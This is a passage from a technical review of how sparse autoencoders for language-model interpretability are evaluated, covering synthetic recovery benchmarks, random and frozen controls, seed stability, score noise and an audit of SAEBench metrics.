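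The supervised dictionary is a strong reference because it shows what a dictionary can achieve on the same activations. But its directions may not be the ones the model uses, since the researchers chose the attributes and another set might work just as well. The method also requires a task that people already understand, which excludes most of what a language model does.

### Scoring recovery on synthetic data

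With synthetic data, researchers know the features exactly. They choose a direction for each feature, decide how often each feature is present, and make each activation by adding up the directions of the features present. They then train an SAE on these activations and compare its latents with the directions they chose.

One common score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) which, despite its name, is an average of cosine similarities. An algorithm pairs latents with features, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With L latents, N features, latent directions w and feature directions d, all of length one, the score is

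$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

F1 measures how reliably latents fire when their matching features are present, rather than comparing directions as MCC does. To calculate it, researchers treat each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature and average the scores.

A dictionary can do badly on both scores and still reconstruct perfectly. Suppose there are three features, for French, law and questions, with perpendicular directions a, b and c. Each has a strength of 1 when present. A third of the texts are French legal documents, a third are legal questions in English, and a third are questions in French about other subjects. An SAE could learn one latent for each kind of text:

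| Latent's direction | Fires on | Paired feature | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/√2 | French legal documents | French | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (b + c)/√2 | Legal questions | Law | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| (a + c)/√2 | Questions in French | Questions | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The dictionary explains 100% of the variance with only one active latent per text, but its MCC is 0.71 and its average F1 is 0.67. Someone who used its first latent to find French text would miss every question in French. The correct dictionary would also explain 100% of the variance, but it would need two active latents per text, so the wrong dictionary looks better on the fidelity-sparsity curve.

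This dictionary has an MCC of 0.71. Some researchers instead count a feature as recovered only if a latent has a similarity to it above 0.8, and by that standard the dictionary has recovered none of the three.

### SynthSAEBench

Most synthetic tests have been small, and papers have tended to design their own. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

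They also gave the features some of the structure that they expect in language models. The most common features fire on up to 40% of activations and the rarest on 0.05%, and an average of 34 features fire on each activation. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees. A specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when its parent, "dog", does, and two features with the same parent never fire together. They also added random correlations between features.

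The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that a language model always has more features than a dictionary has latents. The MCC therefore covers only the 4,096 features that are matched to a latent. The other 12,288 features would have no latent even if the score were perfect.

The test covered five designs (ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, despite the poor reconstruction mentioned earlier. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar scores. Repeated runs gave almost identical scores for most designs, so this test can detect smaller differences than SAEBench can.

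Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, so that the feature directions overlapped more. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less of the variance. They conclude that choosing latents step by step lets Matching Pursuit use accidental overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without bringing its latents closer to the true directions.

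No design recovered the features perfectly. The best average F1 was about 0.88, whereas linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Raising L0 reduced the latents' false negatives but increased their false positives.

### A test with independent features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used simpler data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. They compared TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs. They gave the SAEs settings that seemed to favor them, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, the true average number of active features.

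In one version, every feature was present with the same probability, 0.625%. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found only three of the 3,200. Differences in rarity can't explain this failure. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the result is surprising, because the number of features present varied between activations, which BatchTopK should handle better than TopK.

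In the other version, probabilities ranged from about one in 16 to about three in a million. All four designs explained around 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

These percentages weight every feature equally, however rare it is. With this spread of probabilities, the most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% account for about 99%. A dictionary could therefore miss more than half of the features while missing only about 1% of the firings.

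### Why the two studies rank designs differently

*SynthSAEBench* did not include ordinary TopK, so the two studies directly conflict over Matryoshka, which was best in one and among the three failures in the other. Differences in the data are a likely reason. Nested training helps a dictionary separate general features from specific ones, but the data used by Korznikov and colleagues had no such hierarchy. Their features also overlapped much more. With random directions, their 3,200 features in 100 dimensions would have a closest-neighbour similarity of roughly 0.36, against 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

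But the data can't be the whole explanation, because when Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK still came first and Matryoshka last. At an L0 of 100, the average similarity between each true feature and its nearest latent was 0.83 for TopK, about 0.5 for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and 0.38 for Matryoshka. The designs ranked in almost the same order on explained variance, whereas in the original study Matryoshka reconstructed poorly but recovered the true features best.

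Width may be part of the answer. A dictionary with only 4,096 latents could not average 0.83 over all 16,384 features, so Korznikov and colleagues probably used wider dictionaries than the benchmark recommends. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which Chanin co-wrote, tested several designs at both widths on a slightly simplified version of the benchmark. It also introduced BeFOND, a dictionary method without an encoder. BeFOND finds the active latents in repeated steps, during which overlapping latents suppress one another. The table gives the MCC for each design.

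| Design | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 16,384 latents, revised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.71 | 0.81 | not tested |
| ReLU | 0.60 | 0.65 | not tested |
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.90 | not tested |

With one latent for each feature, Matching Pursuit overtook Matryoshka by a wide margin. On the rarest quarter of features, its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.41 for Matryoshka. The result also depends on overlap. With 4,096 latents and only 256 dimensions, Matching Pursuit had an MCC of 0.68 and Matryoshka 0.51. The claim that Matching Pursuit reconstructs well without learning the features therefore holds only under some conditions.

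The last column may matter most. Vafaii and colleagues retrained three designs with methods that keep latents from dying, a different learning-rate schedule and new sparsity targets. In JumpReLU, for instance, the new training cut the share of dead latents from about half to 2%. The three designs gained between 0.25 and 0.38, far more than the original differences between them, and JumpReLU went from last of the three to first. Each figure comes from a single run, and the L0 targets differed between designs, so the results don't establish a new ranking. But they suggest that a poor result on synthetic data often reflects the training more than the design. Training may also explain some of the failures that Korznikov and colleagues found.

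A ranking from synthetic data therefore depends on assumptions that nobody can check against a language model, including the number of features, their overlap and how rare they are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested other settings for correlation, firing frequency and depth of hierarchy, and Matryoshka usually kept its lead. But they kept the dictionary width at 4,096, and changing the width reversed the ranking in the later study. Their case for narrow dictionaries is reasonable if language models have far more features than any dictionary has latents. If so, Matryoshka's lead is more relevant than its poor result at full width.

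When Korznikov and colleagues compared dictionaries with random controls on real activations from Gemma 2 2B, TopK had no special advantage. They concluded that its success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified setup.

### Do synthetic tests set a minimum standard?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a "lower-bound test". SAEs assume that features are sparse linear directions, and in the synthetic data this is true by construction. They argue that a design that fails under these conditions has little chance of working on a real language model. Nonlinear features, which might explain an SAE's poor results on a real model, can't explain poor results on this data.

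The argument is sound within limits. BeFOND strengthens it, because its average F1 of 0.97 at full width shows that the other methods missed features that can be found. But the argument works as a minimum standard only if the synthetic data are easier than real activations in every way that matters, and they may not be. Korznikov and colleagues say that more realistic data would only make recovery harder. That doesn't follow for a design that relies on structure missing from their data. Matryoshka failed on their independent features but led on several SAEBench tests with a real model, so screening designs with the synthetic test would have ruled it out.

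Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, since real features may not be sparse linear directions. Days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle. *SynthSAEBench* also cites a hypothesis that the arithmetic inside language models arranges representations into many-sided shapes called polytopes. An SAE can recover every direction in a synthetic list and still split a circle into several latents that mean little on their own. A method designed to find circles might do poorly on the synthetic test and well on a real model. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that some concepts may not be linear and warns of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

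One way to find out how much this matters is to check whether methods that do well on synthetic data also do well on real language models. In experiments by Vafaii and colleagues, BeFOND did. On Gemma 2 2B, with 524,288 latents and 50 million training tokens, it scored 0.83 on RAVEL against 0.75 for BatchTopK. It also had a small lead in probing with one latent, although it took 12 to 14 times as long to train. They also tested a simpler method that infers latents in repeated steps. On synthetic data at full width, it scored far above the standard BatchTopK, with an MCC of 0.78 against 0.54, but on Gemma it scored below BatchTopK on both tests at all four widths.

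Synthetic data are more dependable for diagnosing faults than for deciding which design is better. Researchers can change one property at a time, such as the overlap between features, and see exactly which latents go wrong. To support a claim that one design is better, they would need to show that it still performs better when width, overlap, rarity and training method change, and then test the claim on a real model.

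## Random controls, repeated training and noise in the scores

With synthetic data, researchers can compare a dictionary with the true features. They can't do this with a real language model, so they can instead build a dictionary that should do badly and check whether it does. If it scores nearly as well as a fully trained dictionary, the score is weak evidence that training found real features. Researchers can also train a dictionary twice to see whether the same latents appear, and repeat the evaluation of a single dictionary to see whether its score changes.

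### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, alongside three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, so only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so chance largely determines which text makes each latent fire. Training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
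- A soft-frozen decoder can turn each direction, but the cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8.

All the versions trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The headline comparison uses the best handicapped version for each metric, and no single version achieved all of the handicapped scores. Explained variance was 0.79, against 0.85 for full training, and readability was 0.87 against 0.90. Probing with one latent scored 0.69 against 0.72, and RAVEL, which tests whether an edit changes one attribute without changing others, scored 0.73 against 0.72. The table gives averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design with 160 active latents.

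| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The strictly frozen decoder did much worse than full training on explained variance and RAVEL. Its explained variance was 0.58 with the JumpReLU design. The decoder's directions were only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to vary in the same way as real activations. When they drew the directions uniformly, the explained variance for BatchTopK fell to 0.43.

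Probing and readability depend only on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. In the frozen-decoder control, the encoder was trained normally, which makes the good probing score less surprising. The frozen encoder is the more relevant control for these two metrics. It scored 0.64 on probing, where guessing gives 0.50, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on readability. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that track a given concept by chance.

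### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder provides the most striking results, but it has considerable freedom. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The latent may turn to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

This vector has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine similarity with r is exactly 0.8, so it satisfies the rule. Its similarity with u is 0.6. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to a random starting direction, so training can bring a latent to a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any one feature. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.09.

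Several latents can also combine to approximate a feature. If ten latents turn towards the same feature and fire equally, their random parts partly cancel, and their sum has a similarity of 0.92 with the feature, enough to reproduce 85% of its squared length. A concept spread over many latents would be hard to detect from a few of them, which fits the soft-frozen decoder's weak result with five latents (0.72 against 0.85).

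Korznikov and colleagues calculated that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation rules out a close match between a feature and a single latent. It doesn't show that the latents are random, or that they have learned nothing. A test with tighter limits comes closer to that:

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Greatest similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
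|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

RAVEL scores barely fall even when each latent can align only slightly with a feature. Good scores therefore don't require individual latents to align with the model's own features, although people usually assume this alignment when they label a latent and edit it.

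Korznikov and colleagues had reason to expect a similar result. After 5% of training in one JumpReLU run, explained variance had reached 0.80 (it later rose to 0.86), but most directions had barely moved from their random starting points. A dictionary can therefore reach most of its fidelity before it has learned many new directions.

### Do the handicapped versions really match?

Saying that the handicapped versions "match" full training overstates the results as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues compared them with full training 30 times for each metric, across two designs and three model layers. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing with one latent and 20 on RAVEL.

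Many of the tests that found no significant difference were too weak to detect one. The RAVEL scores of the fully trained BatchTopK dictionaries had a standard deviation of 0.049 across the three runs. With that much variation, two versions would have to differ by about 0.10 for a conventional test to distinguish them.

RAVEL is also uninformative at the other two layers. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, full training scored 0.51 and every handicapped version scored between 0.49 and 0.51. A method that changes nothing scores about 0.50, so the scores are similar mainly because none of the versions edits the model successfully. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the scores were only slightly more spread out, from 0.48 to 0.53.

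The controls can fail too, and a new design could then beat them easily. One frozen JumpReLU decoder for Llama explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing, as a dictionary that had learned nothing would. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a design train all three handicapped versions, repeat the training where possible, and report the gap on each metric instead of a single pass or fail. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

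### Dictionaries of untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. In another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model. A third version used the models as they were before training. They trained TopK SAEs on each version and scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens fit a description.

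In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word was represented differently each time it occurred. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the judge was not simply approving every description.

A random network still gives a word similar activations each time it appears. An SAE can therefore learn a latent that fires on one word, and such a latent is very easy to describe. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's firing spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if latents came to represent more abstract ideas. In the randomised models it stayed low, but the readability score did not detect this difference.

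Bricken and colleagues had earlier found clear differences between trained and random models in readability scores for a one-layer model, and the board-game tests had found them in how well latents tracked the pieces. The gap was also larger in Heap and colleagues' smallest model, and it narrowed as the models grew. They also argue that board games are unlike language, where a single word may already stand for a rare concept. The finding about random transformers is still a problem for readability scores, but it does not establish that SAEs learn nothing from training.

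### Repeated runs and shared latents

If a dictionary lists the features a model really uses, retraining the dictionary from a different random seed should produce mostly the same features. In early work, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two random seeds, and other work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents recurred.

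In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) got much lower figures from larger dictionaries. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, just as the MCC pairs latents with true features. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner when matched by encoder direction and by decoder direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but unrelated directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close.

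Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, although both were trained on the same text in the same order. Two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in each of the nine dictionaries had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were readable, although shared latents had better descriptions on average. One unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. Its similarity to the latent it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses some readable latents that another run would find.

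Overlap between runs fell as Paulo and Belrose added latents or let more of them fire at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for ReLU and Gated SAEs than for TopK SAEs, which helps explain the earlier results, since those came from smaller ReLU dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations rather than a universal list of its features.

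According to the Google DeepMind team, every SAE in Gemma Scope began from the same random seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries may partly reflect their common starting point.

### Why some latents do not recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with similarity of at least 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This rule is easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents match the same one. The models and layers also differ, so the 75% doesn't contradict the 30% and 42%.

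About 52% of the latents were stable, meaning that they recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. To compare the two groups fairly, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones fired less than half as often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

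Two training runs can learn different latents that describe the same structure, so an unstable latent isn't necessarily noise. Suppose that some concepts lie in a plane, as the days of the week may. One run might cover the plane with three latents 120 degrees apart, and another with the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees. The closest pairs then have a similarity of 0.5, so none of the latents match, although both dictionaries describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this on a larger scale, with the unstable latents of one run spanning roughly the same part of the activation space as those of another. They also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 features shared a plane, and latents for those features recurred only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

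Measuring stability also partly addresses the problem raised by Heap and colleagues. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a randomly initialised GPT-2, nearly all the stable latents disappeared, even though many descriptions still scored well. Counting recurring latents can therefore reveal a failure that readability scores miss.

A comparison on the same GPT-2 layer suggests that stability is still a poor basis for choosing between designs. The table includes HierarchicalTopK, which trains a single dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

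| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

ReLU was the most stable, but it had the lowest explained variance here and did worst on several SAEBench tests. A training method can also produce the same error in every run, such as mixing correlated concepts when L0 is too low.

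Features with similar directions may have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of the vision model DINOv2, recommends reporting how many matched pairs of features change the output in the same way, as well as how many have similar directions. The share of pairs with matching effects on the output was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

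### The atomic-features theory

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of the same evidence. It assumes that a model builds each activation from a fixed list of M features, called atoms, and that at most K of them are present on any input.

They first prove that such a list is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly while using fewer than K latents at a time, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M latents must sometimes use at least 2K. If the model had 100,000 atoms and used at most 30 at once, a smaller exact dictionary would need 60 or more latents on some inputs. The proof requires the atoms to occur in every combination, with strengths that vary freely. In the earlier example of French, law and questions, every strength was 1, so the proof doesn't apply and a wrong dictionary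 could describe each text with a single latent.

Real dictionaries are neither exact nor large enough to list every atom. A second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is present, and sort the atoms from most to least common. A well-trained dictionary with m latents and suitable sparsity will recover atom i if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

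The sum adds the probabilities of all the atoms too rare to be among the first m, and C is a constant that does not depend on m. A common atom is not replaced with a mixture because that would lose more accuracy than it could gain on the rare atoms. The paper's example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person would need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would be better.

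If the probability of the i-th atom falls as 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of four times as many atoms only if the dictionary is 16 times wider. Simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b:

- Latents in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents.
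- Dictionaries trained on different text should share latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of training sets. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was usually about 1% and never above 15%.
- General features that disappear as a dictionary grows should return when it grows further. For texts beginning with "a", the best single latent became less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and recovered in the largest.

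The third result also supports the finding that overly sparse dictionaries learn the wrong latents. In the main experiment, the larger dictionaries had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave dictionaries of every size the same high number of active latents, the dip disappeared.

These results conflict with Paulo and Belrose's less than the two titles suggest. Peng and colleagues test whether the latents of a small dictionary, which tend to be common, reappear in larger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compare two large dictionaries, which also contain many latents for rare patterns, and the recovery principle gives little reason to expect those to recur. When Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size trained on different text, they found 26–59% overlap, a range that includes Paulo and Belrose's figures. Both groups also find that common latents are the most likely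 to recur.

Paulo and Belrose take the latents that don't match across dictionaries as evidence against a universal list of features, while Peng and colleagues treat the ones that do match as atoms and expect larger dictionaries to find more of them. The three predictions that follow from the atom theory succeeded, but this doesn't prove the theory, because common patterns in text might produce recurring latents even if the model had no fixed list of features. The sharp drop in stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights counts against the simplest version of that objection. The case for the theory would be more convincing if someone ran the same control on the embedding models and tested the predictions on the token-by-token activations that most SAEs describe.

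### Noise when nothing changes

Besides the uncertainty from retraining a dictionary, scores also vary when evaluators rerun a benchmark on the same dictionary, because parts of the benchmark, such as the selection of texts, are random. In an audit published in May 2026, Chanin measured this reseed noise for six SAEBench tests. The table shows results from five evaluations of a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 latents.

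| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SAE Probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated readability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
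| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the gap that two dictionaries need, if each has been through the test once, before the usual 95% standard counts it as real:

$$|\Delta|^{*} = t \, s\sqrt{2} = 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

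Here s is the standard deviation. The factor √2 appears because both scores are noisy. The multiplier t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five evaluations give only a rough estimate of s.

For SAE Probes with five latents, s is 0.002, so the threshold is 3.93 × 0.002 = 0.008. If one dictionary scores 0.800 and another 0.805, the difference is too small to conclude that the second is better. For TPP with 10 latents, s is 0.010 and the threshold is 0.039. The dictionary scored only 0.025 on that test, so another dictionary could score twice as much and the difference might still be due to chance.

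By the same formula, evaluating each dictionary three times reduces the threshold to about 2.3 times s, and evaluating each five times reduces it to about 1.5 times s. The audit gives lower multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, which do not follow from its own formula.

In RAVEL, the score for changing the intended attribute and the score for leaving the others unchanged both varied a lot, but their average hardly moved. Apparently, an evaluation that happens to edit more aggressively gains about as much on the first score as it loses on the second. The average is therefore the score to report.

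Low noise between evaluations of the same dictionary only helps someone compare two particular dictionaries. The combined RAVEL score varied by 0.001 between evaluations, but by 0.049 between training runs in the BatchTopK results from Korznikov and colleagues. Anyone claiming that one design is better than another has to allow for the variation between training runs, which evaluating the same dictionary again won't reduce.

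### Two deliberately broken dictionaries

Chanin also ran a smaller version of each test on two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope dictionary. For the first, Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that every latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. For the second, Chanin replaced the weights with random numbers and adjusted the threshold to keep the same number of latents active.

| Test | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
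|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| SAE Probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated readability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or readability scores, which confirms that these tests depend only on the encoder. A dictionary could get excellent scores on all three tests even if every direction in it were wrong.

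The random dictionary did worse than the trained one on every test. The metrics therefore distinguish a trained dictionary from a wholly random one, but they distinguish it less reliably from the half-trained versions that Korznikov and colleagues built. Random weights still scored 0.74 on probing and 0.69 on readability, so a score of 0.75 on either is much less impressive than its distance from 0.50 suggests.

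### Scores during training and between close variants

Chanin next tracked scores during training, starting with two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Fidelity, both kinds of probing, readability and the combined RAVEL score improved in all four.

SCR and TPP often got worse as training continued. When the evaluator switched off 50 or more latents, TPP fell in all four dictionaries, though with 10 latents it rose slightly. SCR fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries even with 10 latents, in one case by 0.065 per billion tokens. It also fell in both with 20 latents, the number used in SAEBench's main results. Anyone who trusted these scores would conclude that training should have stopped early.

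This conclusion is possible in principle, because longer training could improve a dictionary's reconstruction while making its concepts harder to separate. Chanin assumes that training improves quality overall. The falling scores count as evidence against SCR and TPP mainly because several other metrics improved over the same period and the two tests also had problems on synthetic data.

For the second group, which was meant to test finer distinctions, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. The variants differed only in the number of nested portions sampled at each training step. For each of 34 scores, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of variant and how much from the training run or the moment of measurement.

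Only seven scores clearly separated the variants. Four measure basic properties of the dictionary: the share of latents that still fire, the MSE, the explained variance, and the similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The other three are SAE Probes with one latent, SAE Probes with five latents, and the combined RAVEL score. The variant with one nested portion scored best on the basic measures in every run, but the variant with two scored best on SAE Probes with five latents.

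For nine of the 34 scores, the best variant was different in each of the three runs. Chanin points out that this would happen for about 38% of scores if the winners were random, so nine is not surprising. The true order of the variants is also unknown, and if they are equally good, a metric that can't separate them is working properly. The disagreement between runs is still a reason for caution, because many papers report improvements about as large as the differences between these variants after a single training run.

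The metrics agreed more on the group of very different dictionaries than on the second group. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for the first group and 0.08 for the second, where 1 means two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

### Checking the benchmarks against known features

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for the artificial data in SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin ranked 35 trained SAEs by each test and by their MCC, which measures how closely the latents' directions match the true ones. Readability and RAVEL were left out because they need real language. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC at three settings for the number of latents used.

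| Test | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare to have a latent (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Sparse probing scores tracked the ground truth fairly well, but they bunched near the maximum. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore better for identifying a poor dictionary than for ranking good ones.

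With 10 latents, SCR seems to track quality reasonably well among trained SAEs, but it underrates a perfect dictionary. Chanin built one from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. A plausible reason is that a perfect dictionary keeps the unwanted concept in a single latent, so switching off ten also removes nine unrelated ones. With 500 latents, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores. The 10-latent result also varied across four versions of the artificial data, with the correlation between SCR and dictionary quality ranging from 0.90 to −0.10, although three of those figures rest on only five SAEs each.

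TPP scores had no relation to the ground truth at the standard setting of 10 latents. They did better with more latents, but they tracked MCC more closely on features that the dictionaries had no room to represent than on features they had room for. TPP therefore doesn't mainly measure how well a dictionary has isolated the features. Chanin recommends against both tests for this reason.

### Which conclusions about designs survive

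SAEBench's best-known result was that Matryoshka SAEs led on five of eight metrics, and two of the five were SCR and TPP. Without SCR and TPP, the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs comes from absorption, RAVEL and probing, where the lead was small.

| Earlier finding | Standing after the audit |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka reduces absorption | Still well supported. Chanin did not audit absorption, but a gap of 0.05 against 0.49 is too large to dismiss as noise of the usual size. |
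| Matryoshka edits attributes better on RAVEL | Plausible, if the gap is larger than the variation between training runs. |
| Matryoshka removes concepts better on SCR and TPP | Unsupported. |
| Matryoshka reconstructs slightly worse | Supported, since fidelity scores are the most consistent. |
| ReLU trails newer designs | Supported by loss recovered, absorption and RAVEL, but no longer by SCR or TPP. |
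| The other five designs are hard to tell apart | Strengthened. |
| Wide dictionaries make concepts harder to remove | Weakened, because it relied on SCR and TPP. The finding that they absorb more remains. |
| SCR peaks at moderate sparsity and TPP at an L0 above 400 | Unsupported as advice on choosing L0. |

An unreliable test could also explain why Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared in Pythia-160M.

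The original gender experiment by Marks and colleagues is unaffected, because the audit concerns only the automated version as a way of ranking dictionaries.

### Limits of the audit

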